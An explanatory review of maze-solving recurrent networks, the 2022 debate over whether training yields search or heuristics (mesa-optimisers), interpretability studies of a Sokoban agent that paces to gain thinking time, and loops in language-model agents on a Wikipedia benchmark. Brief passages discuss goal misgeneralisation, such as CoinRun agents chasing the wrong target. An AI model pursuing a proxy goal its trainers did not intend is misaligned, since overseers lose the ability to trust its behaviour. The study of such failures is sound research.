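A researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, who had trained a network of this design on 9×9 mazes in early 2023, watched it work on a 33×33 maze, plotting the output after each of 40 rounds. According to the resulting post, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the network first marks the dead ends as black and the start and goal as white. These marks then spread along the corridors. At a junction the spreading waits until all but one of the branches have a mark, and the junction becomes white if any of them is white and black otherwise. The researcher worked this out from the plots and only afterwards found that the procedure already had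 a name. It is an interpretation of one maze, but it describes the intermediate steps, which a comparison of final answers cannot do. (The same project went on to study a network that plays Sokoban.)

### Three ways to change the maze

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They used the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, and another called PI-Net. Both had been trained on the same 50,000 9×9 mazes, which had no loops and always placed the start at a dead end.

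Anil, Pokle and colleagues introduced PI-Net in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). They argued that extra rounds help a network if it is *path independent*, meaning that it ends up in the same internal state wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly replacing $z$ with $(z+1)/2$ brings any starting number towards 1, whereas repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting number and the number of rounds. Across several tasks, more path-independent networks did better on problems harder than those in training. PI-Net therefore searches for an internal state that its block leaves unchanged, and reads the answer from that state.

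Knutson and colleagues made the mazes larger, let the start have more than one open neighbour, and added loops. The table compares their results with what dead-end filling would do.

| Change to the mazes | Dead-end filling | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99×99 | Always right | Solved all, given 3,000 rounds | Nearly perfect up to 59×59, then worse |
| Start anywhere, 9×9 | Always right | 72% right | 94% right |
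| Loops | Always wrong | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy collapses |

The size result is impressive, but there were only 100 mazes of each size, so DT-Net could still fail on two or three in a hundred. PI-Net's result also depended on a setting outside the trained network, the memory limit of the program that searches for its final state. With a limit of 40 stored states, which Anil and colleagues apparently used, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000.

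How quickly should loops hurt a network that fills in dead ends? A 9×9 maze has 25 squares that are always open, arranged five by five, and 40 squares between neighbouring pairs of them. A maze without loops opens 24 of those 40, just enough to connect everything, which leaves 16 walls that would each create a loop if they were open. Knutson and colleagues use a loop parameter $p$ (they call it *percolation*), the chance that each such wall opens. Dead-end filling gets a maze right only if all 16 stay shut, so it solves a share of

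$$(1-p)^{16}$$

of the mazes, which is 85% at $p = 0.01$, 19% at $p = 0.1$ and 3% at $p = 0.2$. DT-Net's accuracy also fell steeply as $p$ rose above zero. Running it for more than 30 rounds made no difference, just as further rounds of dead-end filling cannot remove a ring.

Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net's answers with those of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and loop parameters, all with the start at a dead end. The answers matched 98.8% of the time, including on mazes where both were wrong. This is much stronger evidence than the size test. Any correct method would match dead-end filling on mazes without loops, but a method that looked for the shortest route would not leave the same useless rings in its answers.

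PI-Net's pictures matched those of dead-end filling less often. They usually looked similar, but in large mazes or mazes with many loops, stretches of white were missing. PI-Net may have learned a rougher version of the same procedure.

All three parts of DT-Net's routine still work in larger mazes. In mazes with loops, the network still recognises dead ends and fills them in, but what remains is not necessarily the shortest route. Knutson and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, as with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. Training did not distinguish "keep the shortest route" from "keep whatever is not a dead end".

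### The start that is not a dead end

The failures with a different start are harder to explain. Dead-end filling never fills in the start or the goal, so it would solve every maze in this test, but DT-Net got 28% of the 9×9 mazes wrong. Some of the random starts would still have been dead ends, and DT-Net solves every maze with a dead-end start, so its accuracy on the others must have been below 72%. Its accuracy was lower when the start had more open neighbours.

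The share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew, and more rounds didn't help. If the network sometimes failed to fill in a corridor, larger mazes would give it more chances to go wrong. The steady failure rate instead suggests a fault in how it treats the start, and many of the mistakes were in the start square or next to it.

The FAR AI account, in which white marks spread outwards from the start, suggests one possible cause. When the start is a dead end, the marks can spread only along the route. A side branch at the start lets them enter that branch too and meet the black marks coming from its far end. A network trained only on dead-end starts would not have encountered this. The explanation is incomplete at best, because Knutson and colleagues mention no similar restriction on the goal, which DT-Net handles well. They also describe no clear pattern in the failures, some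 of which left out large parts of the correct route.

The test suggests that how closely a network appears to match a procedure can depend on the mazes used. Dead-end filling is always right on mazes without loops, so DT-Net's agreement with it there equals DT-Net's accuracy. If all 143,000 mazes had been loop-free, with starts chosen as in this test, and DT-Net had been as accurate as it was on the 9×9 mazes, the headline figure would have been about 72% instead of 98.8%.

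### Adding loops to the training mazes

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with loops, using six values of the loop parameter from 0 to 0.99. They tested the networks on mazes of up to about 30×30 with many values of the loop parameter. The first of the three designs they used was DT-Net, the second was a network with separate layers that cannot run for extra rounds, and the third was IT-Net, a simpler relative of PI-Net. They used IT-Net because PI-Net's training code had proved too hard to adapt.

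Raising the parameter from 0 to 0.01 sharply improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. Knutson and colleagues call the jump surprising, but even at 0.01, about 15% of the 9×9 training mazes have at least one loop, because each maze has 16 walls that might open. Dead-end filling would get all of those mazes wrong, which creates strong pressure during training to learn another method. Similarly, in CoinRun, placing coins randomly in 2% of levels was enough to change what agents pursued.

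When trained on mazes without loops, DT-Net solved the larger loop-free mazes perfectly. As the loop parameter in training rose, overall accuracy increased, but the networks generalized less well to larger mazes. Their answers also no longer matched any procedure that Knutson and colleagues could identify, and accuracy declined as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

The two findings are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over all the test mazes, most of which have loops. A network can improve a lot on small mazes with loops, get somewhat worse on large mazes, and still have a higher average. The test also doesn't fully separate maze size from the number of loops. At $p = 0.01$, a 9×9 maze has 0.16 loops on average, a 29×29 maze has about 2 and a 99×99 maze would have 24, so comparing sizes at the same $p$ also compares different numbers of loops. A cleaner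 test would fix the number of loops as the maze grows. It would also repeat each training run several times, since the results seem to come from one selected network per design and loop parameter.

Learning about loops makes it harder to solve larger mazes, and one guess is that the retrained networks store times that grow with the size of the maze. The natural way to find a shortest route is to flood the maze from the start, one square per round, and record when the flood reaches each square. The route can then be traced back from the goal through earlier and earlier times. In a 9×9 maze these times never exceed 48 steps, so a network might learn to store them only up to about that number. Dead-end filling needs only "open" or "filled" at each square, whatever the size of the maze, which would explain why it carries over better to larger mazes even though it is the more limited rule.

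The network could avoid this loss if each square recorded only which neighbour the flood came from, and the network then followed those records back from the goal. A square has at most four neighbours in a maze of any size, so a local step that handles both loops and large mazes exists, even if training on small mazes doesn't find it.

How well a network handled loops depended on its design as well as its training data. IT-Net did better on mazes with loops than the other designs, even when trained only on loop-free mazes. In one example it drew a shortest route, and in another a valid but longer one, where DT-Net left the loop in. The loop-free training mazes each had only one correct route, so they could not determine what a network should do when there were several.

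### What it would mean to have learned an algorithm

Knutson and colleagues count a network as having learned an algorithm if the algorithm is correct and interpretable and works on harder problems. They conclude that DT-Net has partly done so. Dead-end filling is not a correct algorithm for mazes with loops, and DT-Net doesn't follow it from every starting position. Still, "it learned dead-end filling for mazes that start at a dead end" is a far better basis for predicting DT-Net's behaviour than a list of mazes it has solved. It can be used to predict that DT-Net will succeed on 99×99 mazes, and which squares it will get wrong when there are loops.

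Under a stricter standard, the network must take the same steps as dead-end filling, as well as give the same answers. The FAR AI plots are evidence that it does, and Knutson and colleagues cite earlier work that also found some step-by-step agreement. If the network follows these steps, E, H and I in the small maze above should turn black before D and F, and the number of rounds should grow with the longest chain of squares to fill.

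Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, used a measurement of this kind on looped transformers, which are built from the same components as language models but apply one block repeatedly. The networks did running calculations along a sequence instead of solving mazes. For each position, the researchers recorded the first round after which the answer stopped changing. If the number of rounds grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, the network is probably working through it in order, and if it stays constant, the network has found a shortcut. Most networks that learned the tasks advanced a steady number of positions per round, and their speed closely followed the minimum needed to finish in the rounds allowed during training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also point out that measurements taken after a network has settled on its answer are little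 help in working out how it got there.

DT-Net differs in at least one respect from textbook dead-end filling, where a filled square needs no further attention except to check that it is closed. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether DT-Net can likewise stop updating a pixel's internal state once the pixel's answer is final. They used 32 mazes of 9×9, all of which the network solved at every round from 25 to 120. When they froze each pixel's internal state in the round when its answer last changed, the network solved none of the mazes. It solved 28 when they froze each state two rounds later, and all 32 when they froze it four rounds later. It also solved all 32 when they saved each pixel's answer but left the internal states free to change.

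A pixel's answer can be final while other parts of the network still depend on changes to its state. Zhou and colleagues don't identify what those changes do. The result shows that a pixel's state represents more than "open" or "filled", but it doesn't rule out dead-end filling, since a network might need several rounds to spread the information that a square is closed.

Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net's internal state also usually enters a loop. When they ran the network for more than 3,000 rounds on loop-free mazes, it ended up alternating between two states in 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and 98 of 100 at 59×59. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that the state stops changing once the network reaches a solution. Like an agent with a fixed policy, a network that returns to an earlier state cannot leave the loop, because the block and the maze picture stay the same. The alternation does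 no harm in DT-Net, because both states give the correct solution, but a program that waited for the state to stop changing would never stop in these cases. PI-Net always settled on a single state but still got some of the larger mazes wrong.

### Later attempts at both loops and size

Other networks have handled loops or larger mazes, but none clearly resolves the trade-off between the two. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) showed that a repeated local step can represent shortest-path search. They set a network's weights by hand so that it floods the maze from both ends and traces the route back from where the floods meet. They then trained similar networks from scratch to find shortest routes in 16×16 grids with obstacles. The best design scored about 98% on new grids of that size and 90% on 32×32 grids. It therefore extrapolated on a task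 that can involve several routes, but only to twice the width and with a noticeable loss of accuracy.

Díaz Ramos, Arikan and Baraniuk (2024), in *MazeNet*, trained the design of Bansal and colleagues on 500,000 mazes with loops. When the trained network had to connect two points, it found the shortest route in 99.25% of new mazes. So the design can learn to choose between routes if it is trained on enough mazes with loops. When two routes were almost equally long, though, the output often switched back and forth between them. Díaz Ramos and colleagues added a hand-written check that stops the network as soon as the output shows a complete solution. The check follows the white squares and abandons a branch when it returns to a square it has visited, which is a version of the loop rule. With this check, accuracy rose to 100%, but the training and test mazes were all the same size.

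*Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) varied maze size instead. It trained a different kind of recurrent network on 39×39 mazes. Applied repeatedly, the network was nearly perfect on longer routes at that size, but its performance began to fall at 99×99. DT-Net had a perfect score at 99×99 after training on much smaller mazes, though its mazes had no loops.

Knutson and colleagues varied only the loops when they retrained DT-Net, so it is not known whether a few training mazes with other kinds of starting point would fix its remaining fault, or whether they would also weaken its performance on larger mazes.

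## Heuristics or search, and the Sokoban agent that paces, 2019 to 2026

DT-Net solves mazes by filling in dead ends, a heuristic that fails when a maze has a loop. A network could instead learn to search, working out a solution to each new problem from its description. A search could find a route with or without loops. In 2022, AI safety researchers debated whether training tends to produce heuristics or search. An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has since become a closely studied test case.

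### The argument of 2022

The debate started from a 2019 claim by Hubinger and colleagues. A network that faces many different situations could store the right response to each, but a procedure that searches for a good response when needed could be much shorter. So if training favours compact policies, it should favour policies that search. Hubinger and colleagues called a network that searches a *mesa-optimiser*, because training is itself a search for good weights and has produced a second search inside the network.

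Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, replied that human programmers, unlike gradient descent, favour short programs even when they are slow. An extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It takes hardly any code, but ten different items need about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Gradient descent trains a network through many small adjustments to its weights. The designers fix in advance how much computation the network can do, so any computation it uses to try out candidates is unavailable for producing a better direct response. Vendrov thought the result might well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics, except possibly on problems that offer few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes.

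Vendrov had quoted John Wentworth's earlier statement of the compactness argument, and Wentworth replied in August 2022. They disagreed partly about the word "search". Vendrov meant a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, while Wentworth meant any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store usually finds a free hour first, then picks the shop closest to where they will be, rather than comparing complete plans.

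Efficient search needs heuristics, and if every task needed its own, a general search would be of little use. Wentworth's answer was that heuristics can themselves come from a general method, called *relaxation*, which drops some of a problem's constraints and solves the easier problem that is left. Take a maze and remove its walls. Let $d(s)$ be the length of the shortest route to the goal from place $s$ in the real maze, and $h(s)$ the length without walls. Every route through the maze is still available when the walls are gone, so

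$$h(s) \le d(s).$$

If the agent can walk in any direction, $h(s)$ is the straight-line distance. The standard search algorithm A\* uses such an estimate to choose where to search next, continuing from the place with the lowest $g(s)+h(s)$, where $g(s)$ is the distance already covered. Suppose A\* has followed two corridors for 5 steps each, reaching a point 4 steps from the goal in a straight line in the first and 12 in the second. It continues along the first, which has a total of 9, and turns to the second only when every other place it could continue from has a total above 17.

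Straight-line distance is useful for any goal in the maze, and in most other mazes too. It would mislead an agent in a building with teleporters, where the true distance can be much shorter. Wentworth argued that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, because an environment imposes the same few constraints on everything an agent tries to do in it. The rule against walking in circles likewise depends much more on how moves work than on where the agent is going.

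Wentworth gave two reasons why training might then favour search. The first is that varied problems reward a few general parts over many specialised ones. The second is that search is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a network that can search for any goal can reuse its machinery on the parts of a problem.

Vendrov replied that heuristic generators such as relaxation were a strong reason to expect something like A\* inside trained networks, and became substantially more inclined to expect it despite the computation it requires. The original post now lists Wentworth's two arguments among its caveats. But Vendrov thought that the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same step again, and still rejected the argument from compactness. Vendrov reasoned that if training strongly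 favoured short descriptions, it should be possible to shrink a language model such as GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice it gets much worse after shrinking to about half.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of a research training programme, takes a middle view and compares a trained network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to search through a tree of moves, but years of doing so have shaped the heuristics that produce the move. Researchers should therefore expect to find a messy set of heuristics with some search-like parts, but no separate search module. The post predicts that networks trained on mazes or chess will not solve them by repeatedly applying one procedure. It also says the argument would need rethinking if networks became more recurrent, so the repeated step in DT-Net is not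 evidence against the argument.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner is stuck, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on Sokoban levels of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes. Walls fill the outer edge, leaving at most 8 by 8 squares to play on. The training was *model-free*, meaning the agents had no built-in model of the game's rules and no built-in program for looking ahead.

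Their network, called DRC, has three recurrent layers that each store 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and its memory carries over to the next move. DRC repeats its layers much as the maze networks do, but it learns from reward instead of worked solutions, and it has to act before it can be sure its answer is right.

Guez and colleagues tested DRC for three behaviours expected of a planner: success on unfamiliar levels, learning from relatively little data, and better results with more time to think. DRC showed all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and a network whose structure imitates a textbook planning algorithm solved only 56%. On a plain grid with obstacles, that last network learned faster than DRC and finished at 97%, compared with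 DRC's 99%. Its built-in method was better suited to finding a path than to deciding which box to push first.

These results do not settle whether DRC searches. A large enough collection of heuristics might also solve 99% of levels from one generator, and Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour and left the mechanism open.

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) at FAR AI trained their own copy of DRC and released it for study. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for every step, +1 for each box it puts on a target, −1 for each box it takes off, and +10 for finishing a level. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels, 76.6% of a medium set and 42.8% of a hard set.

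To give the agent time to think, the researchers showed it the opening position several times and let its memory update before it could move. With six of these *thinking steps*, it solved 81.3% of the medium levels, and more steps gave no further benefit. The extra time mostly prevented greedy play. In levels that the agent solved only after thinking, it took longer to place each of the first three boxes but placed the fourth sooner. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking time started by pushing the wrong box, which left another box unable to reach its target. With thinking time, the agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved.

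### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of what happens inside this network. Each layer has 32 grids of numbers, called *channels*, each the same shape as the board. The team found that many channels store planned moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

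Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 store planned moves in this way. Erasing the information those channels carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some of the 59 store pushes planned for within about ten moves, and others store later ones. The network can therefore store a plan to push one box right off a square and, much later, push another box down off the same square.

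The network builds its plans with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies around every square. One set of kernels starts a path next to each box and each target. Another extends the paths, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Here is an idealised example with a box B and a target T in a straight corridor, where an arrow marks a planned push to the right:

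```
square     1   2   3   4   5   6
           B                   T
round 1    →               →
round 2    →   →       →   →
round 3    →   →   →   →   →
```

The kernels that continue a path in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn it, so a path usually turns only when it cannot continue straight. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the channels, which stops a path from growing through the obstacles. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, much as dead-end filling works back up a corridor. This weakens the failed path until an alternative can take over.

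Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in one 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued straight on, turned, and ran into a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall and weakened the path as far as the junction, where another branch grew until it met the path coming from the box. When they changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then made the same change at points in 512 levels where a negative value seemed to have weakened a neighbouring part of a plan. This prevented the weakening 85% of the time in the channels for later moves, but only 49% of the time in the channels for the next few moves, probably because negative values also have other functions there.

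Part of that other work is choosing between paths. If two paths leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other on that square, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker completely. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active.

The mutual suppression appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four more networks, trained separately, also developed channels for planned moves and kernels that extend them, so these features are not specific to one training run.

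### What happens on a larger board

All of this work is local. Leaving aside a few signals that summarise the whole board, each update has the form

$$h_{k+1}(x,y) = F\big(h_k,\,e \text{ on the } 3 \times 3 \text{ squares around } (x,y)\big),$$

where $h_k$ is the network's memory after $k$ updates, $e$ is its encoding of the picture, and $F$ stands for the trained weights. $F$ contains neither the coordinates nor the size of the board. A kernel that extends a path from one square to the next does the same in the middle of a 40×40 board as on a 10×10 one, provided that the neighbouring squares look the same. As in the maze networks, a longer path just needs more updates.

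The last part of the network, by contrast, takes in all the squares of a 10×10 board at once to choose a move, so it cannot accept any other size. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced it with a small read-out that processes each square in the same way and then combines the results. On medium levels, this read-out agreed with the original part about 78% of the time. That is a considerable loss, so some failures on larger boards may come from the read-out rather than the planning.

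The modified network solved 64 of the 484 levels designed by people for human players that were larger than 10×10 in both directions. It solved only 221 of the 486 that were no larger than the training levels, so size was not the only obstacle, and difficulty seems to have mattered at least as much. In three of the easier collections, the network solved between 45% and 74% of the larger levels without thinking time, while in most other collections it solved none. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of a training level.

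A cleaner test used zig-zag levels, in which the agent must push boxes up and down a series of long lanes. Larger levels are longer but require no new kind of decision. The network solved every zig-zag level up to 15×15 and none that were 16×16 or larger, however many thinking steps it had.

Thinking steps did not help on larger boards, which suggests that the agent needed more than extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the paths it plans fade as they grow. On one 40×40 level, a plan could not get beyond 10 to 15 squares. As a simplified example, suppose that each extension multiplies a path's strength by 0.9, and that a path dies out when its strength falls below 0.2. It can then reach 15 squares, because $0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$, but not 16. Boxes and targets are never very far apart on the training boards, so this weakness would hardly ever make the agent fail a level there, and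 training would do little to correct it.

As a remedy, Taufeeque and colleagues tried multiplying the weights that maintain and update the network's memory by a constant. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the level with the misleading branch, which the original network could solve only at 20×20. Their main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix that describes the experiment gives it as 1.2 and shows that, at 1.4, the plan gets stuck in a loop on a 40×40 level and cannot back out. In the caricature, a factor of 1.2 turns 0.9 into 1.08, so paths no longer fade. A factor of 1.4 turns it into 1.26, which strengthens wrong paths as fast as right ones, and the negative values may no longer be able to prune them.

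The agent's way of extending a path carries over to a larger board, but the signal weakens there because its strength depends on paths being short, as they were in training. People who understood the mechanism could correct this without retraining the network, but even the corrected network fails on much larger levels because the signal fades again. The random starting rounds that Bansal and colleagues used in training may have prevented this problem in their maze networks.

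### Walking in circles to gain time

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. This looks like waste that a rule against loops should prevent, since the position is unchanged and every step carries a penalty of 0.1.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves. When they gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also stopped the agent just before it began a cycle and made it think for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it had after walking the cycle, for at least the next 30 steps. An ordinary level takes about 30 steps to solve, so in these cases the cycle had only given the agent time to think.

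The agent's plan improves while it paces. On the hard levels, researchers used probes to read the planned box movements from the network's memory and compared them with what the agent later did. At the start of a pacing cycle, the plan had an F1 score of 51%, against 68% at comparable moments outside cycles, so the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points outside them. The planned paths also grew faster during cycles, by about 2.0 squares per step compared with 1.4 outside them.

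Another experiment gave newly trained agents an action for standing still. Each step of walking still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the agent. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited instead of walking in circles, but the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. Some cycles are probably accidental, since a quarter of the early ones remained even with the thinking steps. Still, training seems to reward pausing in one form or another.

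A rough calculation suggests that pausing to think raises the agent's return on difficult levels but not on easy ones. Between an early stage of training and the end, the share of medium levels that the agent solved rose from 47.9% to 76.6%, and its average return rose from −0.98 to 4.52, or about 0.19 for each extra percentage point. Six thinking steps raised the share by 4.7 points, which would add about 0.9 to the return, while six steps of pacing subtract 0.6. On ordinary levels, the agent fails only 0.7% of the time, so preventing every failure would add little more than 0.1. The calculation leaves out that thinking also shortens some solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to tell difficult levels from easy ones as training went on, because the benefit of forced thinking on medium levels slowly declined after its early peak.

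If a programmer now added the loop rule, the agent would have to make an untried move whenever it returned to a square. In a cramped part of the level, it would soon run out of untried moves that don't push a box. It might then have to push one before its plan was ready, and pushes are the only moves in Sokoban that it may be unable to undo.

The best solution to a level still contains no cycles, but the agent does not yet know that solution. Pacing does not trap it, because its memory has changed by the end of the cycle. The amended rule given at the start, not to repeat an action in the same situation with the same information, needs one more adjustment, because the agent could see the whole board all along and learned nothing new by walking. While pacing, it only worked out more of what followed from what it could see.

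### Circling that gains nothing

The same agent also walks in circles after it has made a level unsolvable, and continues until time runs out. An observer who saw only the moves might not be able to tell this from the pacing at the start, but the agent now has no plan left to improve. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues excluded these cycles from their waiting experiment because they would have made up most of the counts. A rule against loops would not help on such a level, since every alternative also fails, and although giving up would be sensible, the game has no action for it.

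The rule might fix at least one kind of loop. In one training level, the agent put a box on a target, took it off, put a second box on the same target, and kept swapping the two indefinitely. The agent loses 1 point of reward for taking a box off a target and gains 1 for putting one on, so each swap gains nothing, and there is also a penalty for every step. An agent that noticed the repetition and tried a different target might have solved the level. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that such cases are rare.

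To follow a rule about loops, the agent would first have to recognise one. The researchers trained a probe to read from the network's memory whether the agent was in a cycle, and it reached an F1 score of 31%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 12.8%, which implies that about 7% of the steps were in cycles. The probe found some trace of the information, but the researchers conclude that the network probably does not represent being in a cycle. The DeepMind maze agents scored 0.83 on a similar question after training with loop labels, though the two tasks differ in difficulty. The Sokoban agent had no such labels and little need for them. It could pace because no planned push was strong enough yet, and stop when one was. That would explain why a better plan ends the cycles at the start and why they continue on a level where no good plan exists, but the experiments do not test this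 directly.

### Does the agent search?

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another DRC agent and concluded that it plans by a form of bidirectional search. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them is strong. Simple probes given the network's memory could predict which way the agent would next enter each square and which way it would next push a box off it, far better than probes given only the board. In levels with a short route and a long one, Bush and colleagues then added the pattern for a different move to the network's memory and marked the short route as unused. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels where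 the choice concerned its own path and in 80.6% where it concerned a box's path. Random patterns of the same size led it to take the long route 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. The plans also became readable at about the same stage of training as the agent began to benefit from thinking time.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the agent replaces an impossible route in its plan with a longer one, or reassigns a box to another target. The pruning found by Taufeeque and colleagues would produce the first kind of example without the agent judging the route as a whole, because a negative value spreads back from a wall and weakens the path.

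Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked for signs that the network assigns a value to each of several plans, and found none. The network does estimate its future reward, and probes could read this estimate almost perfectly from the network's memory averaged over the board. They think the network probably just counts the squares the agent will step on. They looked for separate values by inspecting the output of one kind of probe by eye, so they could easily have missed a comparison stored in another form.

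Taufeeque and colleagues tested more directly how the network chooses. They gave it a level with two routes for a box, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and started it with both paths complete except for the last two squares. It chose the longer route. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network took whichever path arrived first or, in a tie, the one that arrived more strongly. It usually finds the shorter route because shorter paths take fewer updates to complete, not because it measures their lengths. This heuristic works well as long as all paths start growing at the same time.

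Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless regard the network as a mesa-optimiser. They compare the values in its channels to estimates of how good each move is, because targets raise the values, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the move with the highest one. This comparison fairly describes how moves compete on a single square, but the researchers acknowledge that the values do not reflect the cost of a whole plan.

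Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The network accepts any arrangement of walls, boxes and targets and returns a plan, so within this one game it does search in Wentworth's sense. Bush and colleagues give examples of it planning with extra boxes, and with walls that appear or disappear during the level. It fits Vendrov's definition only partly, because it develops alternatives and drops most of them but does not score complete candidates and return the best. If boxes could be pulled as well as pushed, the agent would presumably go on planning as if they could not, because its kernels encode what a push does. Moving a target only gives the kernels a different starting point. This agrees with Wentworth's view that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal.

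The evidence also supports the middle view fairly well. Besides its regular mechanisms, the network has 21 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret, and a built-in bias towards some directions over others. They cannot yet explain what makes it leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan. But its central process repeatedly applies one small step, which *Clarifying mesa-optimization* had described as unlikely outside recurrent networks.

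All sides agree that DRC is a favourable case for search, because it is recurrent and its levels are randomly generated and offer few shortcuts. A better test of the disagreement is the network without recurrence that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained on the same levels. Future box movements could be decoded from that network too, using probes with an F1 score of 84.5%, and the plan formed over its first few layers. The network had to rebuild its plan from scratch at every move and could not pace, because it had no memory to hold an unfinished plan. Most language models also pass each input through a fixed number of layers, but they can write down an intermediate result and read it back. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests this as a way for them to carry out longer chains of reasoning than a single pass allows.

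## Loops in language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

In a language-model agent, the model is the policy, and it acts by writing. Its designers give it a task and a list of tools in plain text, and it writes a *tool call*, such as a request to open a file or follow a link. A program called the *harness* runs the call and adds the call and its result to the transcript. The model then rereads the whole transcript, which serves as its memory, and writes its next call.

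Recognising a loop should therefore be much easier for a language model than it was for the maze agents, which had to work out from camera images that they were back in a familiar corridor. A language model only has to find the same call, with the same result, earlier in its transcript. Even so, language-model agents have repeated themselves since they were first tested. According to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), AgentBench, a test suite from 2023, found that agents ran out of steps mainly because they repeated earlier content.

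### Finding routes through Wikipedia

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, tested language models on a game in which the player starts at one Wikipedia page and has to reach another by clicking links. The game includes 549,232 pages, and a player can get from any page to any other. At each step the model sees the titles of the current page and the target, up to 50 links, and an ordered list of the pages it has visited. It loses if it hasn't reached the target after 30 clicks. The shortest route takes three or four clicks in an easy game, five or six in a medium one, and seven or eight in a hard one.

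The list of visited pages contains everything the loop rule needs. If a page appears twice, the model has returned to it, and the entry after each appearance shows which link it took. The loop-escape option described earlier needed the same information, as a set of rooms and used doors.

On easy games, Gemini 3 Pro returned to an earlier page in 13% of games and won 62% of those. On hard games, it returned to an earlier page in 86% and won 10% of those, but it won every hard game in which it never revisited a page. Claude Opus 4.5 revisited a page in 92% of hard games. Ziomek and colleagues give its win rate in those games as 1% in one place and 12% in another. The 12% figure must be about right, because Opus won 18% of hard games overall, and games without a revisit can account for at most 8 of those 18 points.

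Ziomek and colleagues read the written reasoning from 18 games by each of these two models, half of them wins and half losses. In nearly all the games with a loop, the model wrote that it was repeating itself. In one game that Gemini 3 won, it clicked from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at step 9 and again at step 15. On its next visit to "Parthenon", at step 26, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop, clicked "Ephesus" instead, and reached the target in time. In a game it lost, it was looking for the Indian village of Rojhuwas and spent most of the last 23 steps going back and forth between "Rewari", the district, and "Bawal", the subdistrict. It kept choosing Bawal because that looked like the most direct route, then returning to Rewari because that page looked most likely to list villages.

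The model seems to recognize the loop without responding usefully, much as in the large DeepMind maze, where good loop prediction didn't lead to a faster return. But a revisit is not always a mistake. A model that goes back to a page with many links to try a different one is following the loop rule, yet the benchmark still counts a loop. The model may also have nothing better to try, because in a hard game it often doesn't know which pages lead towards the target, and an untried link is little more than a guess. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of tool errors, is more informative because it records separately, for each trial, whether the agent treated a result as a problem, whether its next action was different, whether it reached the right end state, and whether it called the same tool three or more times in a row.

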